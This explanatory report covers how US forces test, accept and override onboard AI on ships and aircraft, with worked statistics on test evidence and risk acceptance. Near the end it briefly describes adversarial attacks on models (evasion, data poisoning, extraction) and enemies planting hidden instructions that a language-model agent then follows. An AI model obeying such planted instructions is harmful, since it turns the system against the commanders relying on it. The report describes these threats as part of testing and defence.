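# How armed forces test, buy, accept and control AI systems on ships, aircraft and other platforms

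## What does AI do on a military platform, and what does it mean to accept it?

Armed forces install artificial intelligence (AI) on ships, aircraft and vehicles to steer them, identify what their sensors pick up, help fight off attacks and predict when machinery will fail. A platform is the ship, aircraft or vehicle itself, with or without a crew. Onboard AI is the software on the platform that perceives, predicts, recommends or acts. Some of this software uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many examples. The rest follows rules that people wrote in advance, and it counts as AI when it acts without step-by-step human input.

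Accepting such software involves separate decisions by different people about delivery, safety, security, law and use, and no single official decides that it is fit for service. Most of the public documents on the subject come from the United States, whose Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### Four kinds of onboard AI

Sea Hunter and Seahawk, the US Navy's first medium-sized autonomous uncrewed vessels, steer using navigation software from the company Leidos. Sea Hunter began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, while the Navy ordered Seahawk. In 2026 Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. Seahawk joined the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group, becoming the first medium uncrewed surface vessel to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group. The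 accounts of the voyage and the deployment come from Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*, which relays the supplier's account.

The software must avoid other ships and follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. Touchton (2016), then chief autonomy scientist at Leidos, added in *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* that it should also avoid manoeuvres that would surprise or alarm nearby crews. In outline, the software tracks each contact, computes how close the two vessels will pass and when, works out which rule applies, and orders a change of course or speed. Two ships four nautical miles apart on opposite courses, closing at 20 knots, would meet in twelve minutes.

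Much of that is arithmetic and fixed rules. When two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and radar alone is enough to tell which one that is. But a motor vessel normally also gives way to a sailing vessel, so the software has to recognise one. The early Sea Hunter could not, according to The Maritime Executive's *DARPA Christens (Mostly) Autonomous Vessel*, and relied on a person aboard to do so. Engineers now usually use machine learning to recognise vessels in camera images. Researchers have also tried using it to choose the manoeuvres. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a research review, divides collision avoidance methods into those built on explicit rules, those built on models of vessel motion, and those that learn a policy from data or simulated encounters. The performance of learned policies depends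 on how well the training scenarios cover the situations the vessel later meets.

Recognizing contacts and targets for military purposes is a separate job. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone carried software that could adjust its flight path after the radio link failed and use computer vision to pick out and rank targets. This kind of computer vision is machine learning, but target recognition doesn't always require it. The Israeli Harpy drone was finding and attacking radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and a seeker can recognize a radar by comparing its signal with stored characteristics.

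Combat-system automation connects sensors to weapons. It sorts incoming tracks by threat, proposes or assigns a weapon and, in some modes, fires. Ships have it because a salvo of missiles may leave a crew too little time to handle each one by hand. The standard American example is Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers. According to TWZ's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System*, Aegis relies mainly on fixed rules about factors such as a track's speed, height and heading, but also contains some machine learning.

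The system in that headline, Enterprise Remote Monitoring Version 4, helps crews maintain their ship. It deployed on the destroyer USS Fitzgerald in 2024, and it applies machine learning to about 10,000 sensor readings a second from the hull, engines and electrical plant to recommend repairs. The ship's maintenance leaders check every recommendation. The head of Fathom5, the company behind the system, told TWZ that it had once warned of a failing part early enough for the crew to order a replacement and collect it at the pier. He also said that his engineers retrain and reissue the models four times a year. He would not name the part, and the Navy had not answered questions about it when the article appeared.

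Models that learn to detect machinery faults need examples of failure, and warships supply few. *NSWCPD Applies AI and Machine Learning to Predictive Machinery Health* (Infanti, 2026) describes how engineers at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia produced examples for a high-pressure air compressor. They built a test rig, deliberately caused leaks, inlet blockages and cooling faults, and recorded the vibrations. Their models reduced thousands of vibration features to ten indicators that flagged common faults, though so far only in the laboratory. The engineers want to use such monitoring on uncrewed craft, which have no one aboard to make repairs.

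Planning software runs mostly ashore. The US Navy is putting AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that direct fleets, to anticipate an adversary's moves and recommend courses of action. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza spoke of this in the future tense (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*).

### The three US categories of weapon autonomy

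U.S. policy assigns a weapon to a category once software has a part in the use of force. The Department of Defense defines these categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the munition, so a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. People often describe these three types as having a human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop, respectively.

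The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. The thirty-year-old Harpy was arguably autonomous, while a new drone with far better computer vision is semi-autonomous if it waits for an operator to choose the target. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither the steering software of an unarmed vessel nor Fitzgerald's machinery monitor.

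The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, sent the defence secretary a letter of concern about the memorandum. Officials were still working on the revision in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report that drew on the Washington Post. A revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported from Bloomberg, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

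The same hardware can fall into more than one category. The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius has found a possible target, the operator still makes the final call to attack or abort. In that mode it is semi-autonomous. The category depends on a setting and an operating procedure, since the airframe, sensors and most of the software are the same in both modes. The evidence for this example is thin, consisting of a sales description and an executive's interview, but the reasoning applies to any weapon with more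 than one mode.

A unit cannot pick whichever category suits it. The U.S. Department of Defense gives semi-autonomous weapons lighter treatment only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone with an approved autonomous mode is therefore reviewed as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators rarely use that mode. Commanders need new approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of an exempt category.

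Even with the mode fixed, the boundary can become unclear during a mission. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether an operator or the software selected those targets.

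### The decisions that make up acceptance

Some risk always remains after testing, redesign and safeguards, and somebody has to declare this residual risk tolerable. That declaration is one of six decisions, and agreement on one does not settle the others.

| Decision | What it settles | Who decides | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking delivery | Whether the product meets the contract | Programme manager and contracting officer | Supplier, government engineers |
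| Safety | Whether the residual risk of accidents is tolerable | Approving official of a rank that matches the risk | Safety engineers, testers |
| Cybersecurity authorisation | Whether the software may run on military networks | Approving official for security | Supplier, security testers |
| Legal review | Whether the weapon is lawful, above all under the law of war | Military lawyers | Programme manager |
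| Release to the fleet | Whether units may use it in operations | Service leaders and, for certain autonomous weapons, senior Pentagon officials | Independent tester |
| Use | Whether it should do this task, here and now | Commander | Operators |

The programme manager runs the purchase and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The independent tester works outside that office and reports on how the system performs with typical users in realistic conditions. This report informs the decision to release the system, but the tester does not make that decision. Operators switch the system on and off and monitor it while it runs. The supplier often stays involved for years because a learned model needs updates.

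Seahawk shows how many years can separate the decisions. The Office of Naval Research ordered the vessel for $35.5 million in December 2017, and Leidos announced its delivery in April 2021, according to Shephard Media's *USN receives Seahawk unmanned vessel*. In 2022, according to the U.S. Navy, the programme office was still the main operator of both prototypes. In August 2025, the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* still listed them as vessels for research and experimentation. The operational deployment came in 2026, about five years after delivery.

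The U.S. Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however it was bought. A prototype used on a real mission, rather than in an experiment, is therefore a fielded weapon and needs a release decision even if officials still call it a prototype.

A Pentagon memorandum of October 2026, which covers only counter-drone systems, treats several of these approvals as separate bottlenecks. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it provides for a faster common process for cybersecurity authorisation, forbids a second weapons-safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and generally limits legal reviews to ten days. It also addresses permission to use radio frequencies, another approval that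 many platforms need. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November.

The commander decides last, and again for every mission, whether to use the system. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing, approval and operator training, which rules out some uses but does not require anyone to use the weapon. The two officials in charge of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort begun in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, want commanders to have more say over which systems they get. They wrote in a letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

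Officials do not always know whether an AI system will be continuously monitored after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

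### Override, restriction and shutdown

People who work with an accepted system can still overrule it in three ways. One way is an override, which replaces or cancels a single action. Suppose a ship's navigation software begins a turn to avoid a fishing boat, but the officer of the watch sees through binoculars that the boat has stopped to haul its nets. The officer cancels the turn and holds course, and the software goes on steering afterwards.

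A restriction is a limit that someone sets beforehand, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake as it happens. For example, the captain's standing orders might allow the same software to steer only in open water with at least two miles' visibility, so that a sailor takes the wheel before the ship enters harbour.

A shutdown switches the software off or disconnects it from the equipment it controls. If a bad update makes the machinery monitor raise a false alarm every few minutes, the chief engineer can disconnect it and send sailors to read the gauges, as they still do on many ships.

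All three appear in Directive 3000.09, though not under these names. Operators of supervised weapons must be able to end an engagement, weapons must stay within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and trained operators must have clear procedures to deactivate functions. An override requires someone who is watching, understands the situation and has time to act. A restriction can hold even without radio contact, provided the software itself enforces it. A shutdown is safe only if something else can take over the work, which is easy to arrange for a machinery monitor but much harder for the steering of an uncrewed ship.

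### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a fleet commander wants a medium uncrewed vessel, about the size of the 145-tonne Seahawk, on patrol within six months. The vessel has two main onboard AI systems. The navigation system follows the collision rules by fixed logic and has already been used on another vessel. The target-recognition system uses a learned model to sort contacts into merchant ships, fishing boats and warships, and its supplier trained it mostly on images from other waters. At first the vessel will carry no weapons and will report what it finds to a destroyer, but the commander has asked for the option to add missiles later.

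If the vessel is an unarmed scout, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the vessel itself, though it still needs delivery, a safety decision, cybersecurity authorisation and release to the fleet. It is less clear what happens if the destroyer fires based on the vessel's reports, because the directive deals with weapon systems and barely covers networks in which one platform finds the target and another shoots. If the vessel carries missiles, it also needs a legal review, and its category depends on whether an operator selects each target or the software may do so. The programme manager has a delivery date from the suppliers and the commander's six months have already begun, but the independent tester wants trials in fog and among fishing fleets.

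## How are these systems tested, and how much can the tests show?

Engineers usually test onboard AI in five stages. They try it on stored data, then in simulation, then on the platform's own computers with simulated sensor signals. They then run developmental trials at sea or in the air, and finally an operational test with an ordinary crew. Each stage is more realistic than the one before, but slower and more expensive. A recognition model can sort thousands of stored pictures in an hour, while a vessel may meet only a handful of other ships in a day. The stages overlap because engineers take the software back to the laboratory when a fault appears at sea.

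The main American rulebook for the last stage is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It took effect in December 2024 and was still unchanged in July 2026, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such manuals. Operational testers may use data from every earlier stage, including the supplier's own tests, so the manual has rules for those stages too. Developmental testing also has its own guidance in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, and a companion on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025), published in September.

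### Tests on stored data

The target-recognition system on the hypothetical patrol vessel has to tell warships from merchant ships and fishing boats. Testers first run it on labelled pictures that were not used to train it and count its mistakes.

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers fit the model to a training set and use a validation set from the same source to adjust its settings. They share a test set with the testers, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves. It shares no examples with the other sets, and it should represent real operations and include conditions that the training data lacked. The secrecy matters because developers who see the same test repeatedly tend to adjust the model until it does well on that test, even if it has become no better at recognising ships.

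A single score can mislead. Suppose the independent set contains 1,000 contacts, 50 of them warships, and the model labels 60 contacts as warships, 45 of them correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 98%, but a model that never reported a warship would still be 95% accurate. The tested model's recall, the share of real warships it finds, is 90%, and its precision, the share of its warship labels that are correct, is only 75%.

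Precision also depends on how common warships are among the contacts. If only 10 in every 1,000 contacts on the patrol are warships, the same model will find nine of them and wrongly flag about 16 other vessels, so only a little over a third of its alarms will be right.

Stored pictures cannot show what happens after a decision. Once the vessel turns, its camera's view changes, and the other ship may react. The score also applies only to the trained model that was tested. Training involves chance, so developers who train again on the same data may get a model that behaves differently.

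### Simulation and hardware in the loop

In a simulation, the software's decisions change the input it receives next. Engineers can test the vessel's navigation system on thousands of crossings, vary the speed, visibility and number of fishing boats, and include near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage at sea.

The results are only as good as the engineers' models of the sensors, the hull and the other ships. If every simulated fishing boat obeys the collision regulations, the trials do not test how the system responds to a boat that breaks them. Software that learned its behaviour in the same simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Operational testers therefore have to put a simulator through verification, validation and accreditation. They check that it works as designed, compare it with real-world measurements and obtain approval to use it for a particular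 purpose.

Testers can also combine real and simulated elements. A real vessel might steer through an empty test area while engineers feed simulated ships into its radar data, so that it has to navigate as if through a crowded strait. The Pentagon calls such mixtures "live, virtual, constructive". "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people using simulated equipment.

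For hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers put the vessel's actual computer on a bench, sometimes with its steering controls, and feed it simulated signals. This exposes late messages, overheating processors and crashes when a sensor stops sending data. Engineers often compress a model to fit it onto an onboard computer, and evaluators have to consider how that affects its performance. Delays matter more on faster platforms. In two seconds, two ships closing at 20 knots get about 20 metres nearer, while two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour get more than a kilometre nearer. The tests can't show how salt on the lens affects the camera, because the images are still simulated.

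### Developmental trials and the X-62A

In a developmental trial, engineers test at sea or in the air whether the system meets its specification. Specialists run the system, usually with a safety crew standing by.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their AI software onto it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their algorithms had gone from simulated dogfights to a real fighter in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, in some of which machine-learning software flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

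The team raised the risk gradually. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor its systems and switch between AI programs. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could swap algorithms aboard the aircraft in minutes, so pilots sometimes tested software from two projects within hours of each other.

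The flights are good evidence that a careful team can test learned software in close air combat, but they show little about how well the software fights. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often it had beaten the human pilot, and the programme manager said the flights were meant to demonstrate safe testing. The results are also limited as evidence about uncrewed aircraft, because the test flights had safety pilots who could take over. That protection makes it acceptable to try software that nobody fully trusts yet, and an uncrewed aircraft with the same software would lack it.

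Trials of this kind are also limited, both at sea and in the air, because the people running them know the software well. They may work around a confusing display without noticing, whereas a newly trained sailor might get stuck.

### Operational test with ordinary crews

In each US service, an operational test agency does the independent testing. For the patrol vessel, the agency would watch sailors on a destroyer, with their normal training and instructions, handle the vessel's reports at three in the morning alongside their other duties.

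Under the manual, testers measure how often the system does its tasks correctly and how much work it can handle. They also check whether users can predict what it will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users notice and react when it does something unexpected. Only a test with ordinary crews is likely to reveal, for example, that tired sailors take the label "unknown" to mean "harmless".

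Testers judge the whole system as well as its model. A recogniser with 90% recall is of little use if its reports reach the destroyer after the contact has gone. One with lower recall may be good enough if a sailor checks every doubtful picture.

Operational tests are short, and no exercise fully reproduces an enemy who is fighting to survive. The tests also tend to come late, when changing the design is expensive. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Pentagon involve testers while programmes are still planning what to buy, test in repeated rounds and collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

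### How much a failure-free record proves

Suppose that the navigation software fails in a fraction *p* of encounters with other vessels. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out a given *p* at 95% confidence once this chance has fallen to 5% or less, which requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, testers need 299 encounters without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. At this confidence level, software that fails at or above the limit being tested would pass at most one time in 20. The real failure rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test does not show that. If one failure occurs, testers need considerably more trials to support the same claim.

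| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the team can stage five encounters with fishing boats a day, 299 encounters would take 60 days, a third of the fleet commander's six months, and 2,995 would take about 20 months. The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If the independent tester wants the 1-in-100 assurance separately for clear days, foggy days, clear nights and foggy nights, the team needs 299 encounters in each, or 1,196 in total.

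For software that runs continuously, testers can count hours. If failures happen at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *r* of about 3/*T* after a test with no failures.

HII, an American shipbuilder, reports that its vessel autonomy software has run for 2,200 hours in government-led tests and 12,000 hours at sea in all. Even if no failures had occurred, the 2,200 hours would only put an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 730 hours, or one a month of continuous running. The full 12,000 hours would lower that limit to about one per 4,000 hours. At that rate, a vessel would still average about one failure per six-month patrol, which lasts roughly 4,400 hours.

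How serious that would be depends on what testers count as a failure. They might count both a collision and an unnecessary turn in empty water, but the Navy could tolerate a turn like that every month. The worse the failure, the rarer it has to be, and the less testers can prove in a few thousand hours.

The X-62A flights give a much looser bound. If the safety pilots did not take over on any of the 21 flights, the data would still be compatible with a takeover rate of up to 13%.

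### Why test hours cannot simply be added together

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate. The X-62A's rate may well have changed over the 21 flights, as updates can remove one fault and introduce another, and Edwards counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in that period.

Suppose, for illustration, that HII's 12,000 hours were spread evenly over six versions of the software. The current version, which would steer the next vessel, would then account for only 2,000 of those hours. Its failure-free bound would be one failure per 670 hours, which is worse than the figure from the government tests alone.

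Hulls also differ. A heavier vessel takes longer to turn and stop, and a radar on a shorter mast has a shorter range. Software that makes one vessel give way in good time may therefore turn another too late, even if the code is unchanged.

The waters where a vessel is tested may make the largest difference to what its test hours show. A vessel can cross hundreds of miles of open ocean without meeting another, which tests the reliability of its computers but does little to test collision avoidance. An hour in the Singapore Strait might involve more encounters than a week in the middle of the Pacific. The number of encounters of each kind is therefore a better measure of collision-avoidance testing than the number of hours.

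An update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, so discarding all earlier evidence each time would be too strict. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and investigate every difference in behavior. If the versions differ only in, say, how they handle anchored ships, the earlier evidence on crossing ships keeps much of its value, but someone has to make that argument and show the comparison. The manual requires testers to record when developers retrain a model, even during a test, and how any change in performance relates to earlier results.

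### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and rare events

Engineers can read the rule that the navigation software applies to crossing vessels and concentrate their tests around the point where the software's output changes. A learned recogniser contains no readable rule, so they have to test it on a sample of inputs. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

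The supplier trained the patrol vessel's recogniser mostly on pictures from other waters. If local fishermen use a type of boat missing from those pictures, the recogniser will still give the boat one of its three labels, possibly with high confidence. Testers can add local boats to the independent test set if they know which boats to expect. A high score on pictures that resemble the training set is poor evidence of how the recogniser will perform on a new coast. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate.

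The failure-free calculation assumes that conditions come up about as often in the test as they will in service. But an enemy looks for the conditions in which the software fails and produces them on purpose. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a warship for a freighter only when stacks of containers cover the warship's gun. That mistake might happen once in 10,000 encounters in peacetime and in every encounter during a war.

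The manual therefore requires testers to try four kinds of attack. They try to fool the model with misleading inputs (evasion), tamper with the data that developers use to build or test it (data poisoning), query the system (interrogation) and draw information out of it (extraction). A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If every attack fails, a better-equipped enemy who has captured a vessel and can study its software for months may still find one.

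Some rare dangers arise unintentionally, and they affect rule-based software too. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, testers need 29,956 trials without a failure, which only simulation can provide. But a simulator contains only the rare events that someone thought to include, so it may omit a case such as a tug towing a barge on a long, unlit cable.

### Language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model works towards a goal in many steps. It searches for information, uses other software and decides what to do next based on the results. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing.

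DoD Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover these agents. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which researchers often use to train steering software on simulated encounters. It also excludes generative AI until test methods for it have matured.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents. One is that repeating a trial gives much the same result. Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at settings that users expect to make them consistent, and in an agent a small early difference affects every later step. Two headquarters staffs could give the same problem to the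 same planning agent and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

Testers therefore need many more runs. If an agent mishandles a certain situation in one run out of 20, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester needs 59 runs. Testing 299 situations 59 times each would take 17,641 runs.

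An agent's memory also causes problems. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The stored information also changes the agent's later behaviour, so the agent on duty no longer matches the one testers examined. Nothing prompts a new test, because nobody has installed an update.

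An agent also chooses some of its own inputs. Testers can decide which databases it may consult, but not exactly what it will read there. An enemy might plant a document with hidden instructions that the agent then follows. An agent can also take a dangerous step and still reach a correct final answer, so testers have to examine the whole sequence of steps. They can use another language model to grade thousands of these sequences, but in the first benchmark to compare such graders with expert judgements, none did well on every type of task.

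Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims. Testers might be able to show that an agent in a purely advisory role, with a fixed list of tools, varies between runs by no more than a measured amount, while separate software blocks any action on a forbidden list. The evidence would have an expiry date. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and their sources are public, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Published measurements support their point about variation between runs in language models generally, but how much that variation would matter in a working headquarters is still an inference.

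The paper does not cover the patrol vessel's two main systems, because one follows fixed rules and the other is a conventional recognition model. It would cover a planning agent at fleet headquarters that decided where to send the vessel.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

The services' agencies run operational tests, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of scandals, including the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

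On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff until then. Official counts of its authorised civilian posts are higher. Warren's letter gives 126, citing GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), but that audit's own breakdown by department adds up to 89. According to the same breakdown, the office was back up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. GAO found that the naval team, which would oversee the testing of a vessel, fell from 15 posts to six and then rose to eight.

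In his order, Hegseth blamed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) reported that unnamed sources believed the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had also contributed to the decision.

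Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office could get weapons into service faster but might remove independent oversight. Other former officials, in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), were less worried. They expected poorer second opinions but thought safety might not suffer. The services still run their own tests.

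GAO concluded that the cut had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the programmes on its list, even though the list had shrunk from 265 to 173 in a year. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Staff assigned to particular weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster buying route. Some staff feared that the services might choose this route to avoid operational tests.

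The size of the list matters for AI because the office approves departures from DoD Manual 5000.101 only for programmes on the list. The audit did not look at AI separately, and the staff were describing a risk, with their own office's future at stake. Congress had ordered the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office missed the deadline and had still not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

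Outsiders could once use the office's annual reports to look up how particular weapons had performed. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these unclassified reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. Warren demanded in her letter two weeks later that the reports go back online.

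## Who signs for the risk that testing leaves?

When the trials end, the programme manager knows roughly how often the software failed and in what conditions. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In the US armed forces, that person's rank depends on how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. A weapon that selects its own targets may also need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, and every new weapon needs a legal review.

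### Severity, probability and rank

The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method for managing the risk of accidents. It covers hazards in hardware and software from design to disposal. It defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so no fixed accident rate makes a system acceptable.

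Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and give each a severity and a probability over the system's whole life. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone partly disabled, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Engineers then look up the combination of severity and probability in a table, although people often describe the method as multiplying the two. The probabilities below are the example values in the standard's appendix.

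| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

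For years, the Pentagon's acquisition instructions have required the service's acquisition executive, who in the Navy is an assistant secretary, to sign for High risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, signs for Serious risks, and the programme manager signs for Medium and Low risks. A representative of the users takes part throughout. This representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the standard as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a guide for acquisition staff.

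Each acceptance covers one configuration of hardware and software during one event, such as a sea trial or a deployment, so the first trial and the first patrol may need separate signatures. If accident reports later show that a hazard is more likely than the engineers thought, an official has to accept the revised risk.

The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation by two Pentagon officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), linked that amendment to a departmental plan for reducing civilian harm and reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The department was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. It would issue a new edition, 882F, only if it chose revision. Meanwhile, programmes must assess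 hazards from AI and autonomy through the same process as any others, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

### How much the software controls

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break by watching similar pumps wear out. But a software fault is present in every copy from the first day and appears whenever the right conditions occur, so engineers can learn little about it from past failures of other programs. The standard therefore adds a second scale for software, which measures how much the program controls and whether anything else could prevent an accident.

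| Control category | What the software does | Example | Level of rigour if an accident could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no dependable chance for a person or safeguard to step in | Steering when a boat appears at close range | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard | Steering in open water under supervision | 1 |
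| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Proposing a turn that an officer must confirm | 2 |
| Influential | Gives safety-related information, but no accident follows if the operator does not act on it | Suggesting routine maintenance | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor informs decisions about safety | Sorting the crew's post | 5 |

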